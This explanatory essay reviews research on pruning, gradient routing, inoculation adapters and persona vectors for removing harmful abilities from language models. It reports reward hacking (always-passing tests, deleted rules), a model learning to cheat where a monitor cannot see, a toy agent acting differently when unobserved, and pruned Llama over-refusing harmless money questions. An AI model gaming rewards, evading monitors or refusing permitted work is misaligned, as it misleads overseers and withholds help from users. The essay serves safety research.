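The table shows the largest falls that came with a drop of at most five percentage points on a general-knowledge quiz. The pruned models often produced repetitive or meaningless text. More frequent refusals can't explain the falls, because the researchers had disabled refusals in these tests.

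These figures somewhat overstate the effect of pruning, because they come from the collection of requests that the researchers used to choose their settings. The effect is real, but "removed" is too strong a word for it. On 150 requests from another collection, under similar conditions, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 0.46.

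The controls are good. Pruning random weights of similar size in the same parts of the model did almost nothing, and pruning the next-best weights reduced harmfulness less than pruning the best ones. The researchers couldn't separate factual knowledge with the same method, because the models lost their ability to write harmful answers about as fast as they lost their knowledge of trivia. The method evidently doesn't find a removable set of weights for every ability.

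The weights also contributed to more than one kind of harm. Orgad and colleagues selected weights using a single category, such as malware, and left out any request that also belonged to the category they planned to test. Pruning those weights still greatly reduced harmful answers in other categories, such as hate speech. Csordás and colleagues' networks, by contrast, had learned addition separately for each sum.

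The side effects of pruning were mostly on related abilities. All three models became more cautious, and the general ability that suffered most was following instructions. Llama began refusing most harmless questions about money, probably because its safety training had taught it to refuse some financial requests. The models could still explain why a request was harmful, once the researchers had stopped them from refusing to discuss it. Llama only partly kept its ability to recognise harm, although Orgad and colleagues say this ability survived. It labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful after pruning, up from 2%.

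It is unclear whether this result depends on structural modules, because the researchers chose weights for their effects and did not measure how densely they were connected. Pruning the relevant weights in five to seven consecutive layers was enough to disable refusal. Disabling harmful answers required pruning across half of Llama's layers, and no half of the layers was enough in either Qwen model. The harmful-answer weights therefore have a separable function but are not concentrated in one place. They also aren't a complete module, because a model that kept only these weights couldn't write anything.

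Much of the separation seems to come from safety training. With refusals left in place and the same loss of general knowledge, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the safety-trained version of Llama but by 48% in the version without that training. Orgad and colleagues also tested OLMo-3-7B, which its developers released at several stages of training. With refusals disabled and a loss of up to ten points on the quiz, pruning reduced harmfulness by 39% after the model had learned to imitate good answers, and by 94% after the next stage, in which it learned to prefer good answers to bad ones. The stages differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that training against an unwanted behaviour may make it easier to cut out.

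Writing harmful answers on request is quite different from deception or goal-directed agency, but a second experiment by Orgad and colleagues studied something closer to a trait. When developers train a model on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as bad medical advice, it sometimes starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues found a small set of weights that contributed to this wider misbehavior. When they pruned those weights before the training, the model still learned the bad advice but misbehaved less on other subjects. In most cases, pruning weights found with one kind of bad advice also reduced the misbehavior caused by another kind. Pruning the harmful-answer weights did not consistently reduce it, so the two problems seem to depend on different weights.

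### Can a removed ability come back?

In an early study with discouraging results, Lo, Cohen and Barez (*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, 2024) trained DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to pick out names in text. They ranked its neurons by how distinctively they responded to place names and set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's score on the task, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After they retrained it for two passes through the training data, the score rose to 0.915. Place names now activated neurons in earlier layers, and many of those neurons had responded to similar things before.

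This experiment is a harsh test of Ngo's plan, because Ngo hoped to retrain on safer material, while the retraining data here contained the names that the pruning was supposed to remove. It is also unclear how well Lo and colleagues had located the concept. In a related model, DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons reduced performance on the task more than removing the half they had selected.

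Orgad and colleagues tried both kinds of retraining. Training the pruned models on a small set of harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, though some of the new answers had the right format but no usable content. The researchers conclude that pruning disrupted how the models produce harmful answers but left much of the underlying knowledge in place. Anyone who can retrain a pruned model can therefore undo most of the protection.

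They also trained the original and pruned models on harmless instructions, which is known to weaken safety training by accident. This is closer to what Ngo had in mind:

| Model | Harmfulness of original model after harmless training | Harmfulness of pruned model after harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.15 |

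Nobody tried to bypass the models' refusals in this test. Pruning gave Llama lasting protection, but the largest model kept only about a third of the benefit. The test covered three models from two families, so it's hard to tell whether size explains the difference.

### Deciding in advance where an ability goes

An ability is easier to remove if developers decide where the network will store it. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing restricts this by multiplying the learning signal by a mask, usually 1 where an example may change the network and 0 where it may not. All the neurons still contribute to the prediction, but the example changes only the chosen ones.

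Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 700 million parameters. They picked 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Then, following nearly all of Ngo's recipe, they deleted those neurons, retrained the model briefly on general text, and gave it two virology documents to see how much it would relearn.

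Deleting the neurons at first raised the model's error more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology (by 1.69). After the retraining, error was only 0.03 above its original level on general text but still 0.18 above it on virology. General ability therefore recovered more fully than virology, as Ngo hoped, but the retraining also undid most of the damage to virology.

The effect went beyond the 20 words. When the researchers left those words out of the measurement, error on the virology text was still 0.17 higher. They call this absorption. In their explanation, routing a few examples creates useful features in the chosen neurons, and those features then help the model predict related, unlabelled text. Because the predictions are already fairly good, little error remains to train the rest of the network to learn the same features.

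Absorption is routing's main advantage over filtering, the practice of leaving dangerous text out of the training data. If a filter misses a document, the whole network learns from it. With routing, much of what the model learns from a missed document still ends up in the removable part. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with children's stories, routing removed a topic more thoroughly than filtering when only some of the relevant stories had labels, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

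Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage by blocking the final change to each weight instead of blocking the signal on its way through the network. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero and counted how many steps of retraining it took to bring biology back to the level of an ordinary model:

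| How the researchers removed biology | Retraining steps needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| Conventional unlearning, applied after training | 50 |
| Leaving out articles on biology | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment | 350 |
| Reserving weights for biology, then setting them to zero | 350 |

By this measure, the model had about as little knowledge of biology as if it had never been trained on the articles. The method made training on other subjects about 5% to 6% less efficient. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the general weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. That trend is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny.

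Roland and colleagues extended the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters, using their switchable modules to hold dangerous knowledge. In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and retraining restored the knowledge about as slowly in both cases. The difference in how well models predicted the subject with and without the module grew with scale. But larger models without the module still predicted the subject better than smaller ones did, so the growing difference doesn't mean that larger models are safer in absolute terms.

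A simpler method did almost as well in their main tests. They filtered the dangerous text out of the main training run, then trained a small set of add-on weights on each subject. This suggests that keeping the knowledge in a separate part matters most. Routing did better when half the data had no labels, and its modules also worked better when several were switched on together.

Anthropic has not used the method in any of its Claude models. Its researchers and their collaborators measured only how well models predict text, not whether someone could use them for dangerous work. Some dangerous abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

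None of these methods requires structural modules. The reserved neurons share the residual stream with all the others, but researchers chose where to put them, so they don't need the search that made structural modules important to Ngo. However, someone has to label at least part of the training data. That is feasible for virology, which has its own vocabulary, but much harder for a trait like deception, which can appear in text on any subject.

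### Teaching a model to misbehave in a removable part

Ngo suggested that developers might deliberately train an AI system to misbehave in limited ways, so that it forms a module for the misbehaviour, and then remove that module. He called the idea counterintuitive and highly speculative.

Cloud and colleagues tested something similar in a toy world where a program moved around a small grid towards either a diamond or a ghost. The researchers wanted it to reach diamonds, but could see which one it had reached only some of the time. When they penalised the ghosts they saw, the program learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to approach nearby ones when unobserved. When they instead trained a separate part of the network on each behaviour they saw and then removed the ghost part, the program headed for diamonds even when unobserved.

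Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The unwanted behaviour was reward hacking, or earning rewards in ways the developers didn't intend.

In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a sum that reached a target. It returned one program with its solution and another that tested the solution, and it earned the reward if the two agreed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or swapping the problem for an easier one. An automatic monitor caught every test that always passes but neither of the other tricks.

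Ward and colleagues added two groups of neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete. The training worked as follows:

1. The model attempts problems with both groups switched on, and receives the reward even when it cheats.
2. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the group for deletion learns from it. Otherwise both groups learn.
3. In between, the model practises separate programming problems, on which it can't cheat, with only the group to keep switched on.
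4. After training, the researchers delete the other group.

Before the deletion, the model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterwards, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the researchers instead used the monitor to penalize cheating, the model stopped using the trick that the monitor could catch, but in about 26% of attempts it deleted the rule about reusing numbers, and a developer relying on that monitor would have seen no cheating.

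The advantage probably comes from continuing to reward open cheating, since training then puts little pressure on the model to learn to cheat in secret. Ngo's suggestion looks good in this sense, because allowing some misbehaviour during training led to less of it afterwards.

But the module existed only because the researchers had routed the misbehaviour into it. In one comparison, both groups learned from every attempt, and the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the researchers deleted one group at the end as before. The experiment therefore supports training misbehaviour into a chosen part of a network, rather than waiting for a module to emerge and then looking for it.

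The method also needs a monitor that catches at least some of the misbehaviour, and it lets the model misbehave until training ends. That is harmless in a number puzzle, but less so if the model has access to real computer systems during training. Reward hacking in this game involves only a few recognisable tricks, but if deception consists mostly of abilities that honest conversation also uses, there may be much less that the method can separate out and remove.

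Another version of the suggestion puts the bad behaviour in a separate add-on before training the model. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), researchers trained a small add-on to have an unwanted trait, attached it to a model and froze it. They then trained the model on data that would otherwise teach the trait, and removed the add-on. Over nine experiments, they compared this method with two controls. An add-on with random weights made little difference, and one with an unrelated trait helped in several cases, but clearly less than the one with the unwanted trait. The unrelated add-on's partial success is a reason for caution, because the model may have learned to show the unwanted trait only when something is attached to it. If so, the trait is still there and something else might bring it out.

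### Directions instead of modules

Researchers can also monitor or suppress a trait without finding any neurons that specialize in it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. To find one, they subtract the model's average activations over answers that don't show the trait from its average over answers that do.

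With two neurons, the average activations might be (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 2) for frank ones. The difference is (2, −1). We score a new answer by multiplying its activations by these numbers and adding the results. Activations of (3, 0) give a score of 6, and activations of (1, 2) give 0, so the first answer looks much more flattering. Neither neuron is a flattery neuron, since both are active on average for both kinds of answer. So the method works even when features are in superposition, and it doesn't require structural modules or functional modules made of neurons.

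Someone can use the direction to watch for a trait, or subtract it while the model runs to weaken the trait. Subtraction doesn't change the weights, so the trait returns when the subtraction stops. Deleting a module removes its weights, so the module can't be switched back on, although the model can still relearn what it lost. A direction can also be a sign of a behaviour without causing it, a problem that also limits probes.

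*Persona Vectors* also describes a use for these vectors in training, called preventative steering. The method adds the direction for an unwanted trait while the model learns from risky data, and stops adding it afterwards. Because the model already has the trait during training, the data push its weights less in that direction. *Inoculation Adapters* uses the same logic, but with an add-on instead of a direction.

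Ward and colleagues compared their method on the number puzzle with preventative steering, which used a direction for reward hacking. Steering reduced cheating without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer problems than the one with the deleted neurons. On this task, at least, a removable part worked better than a direction, but the researchers had built that part for the purpose.
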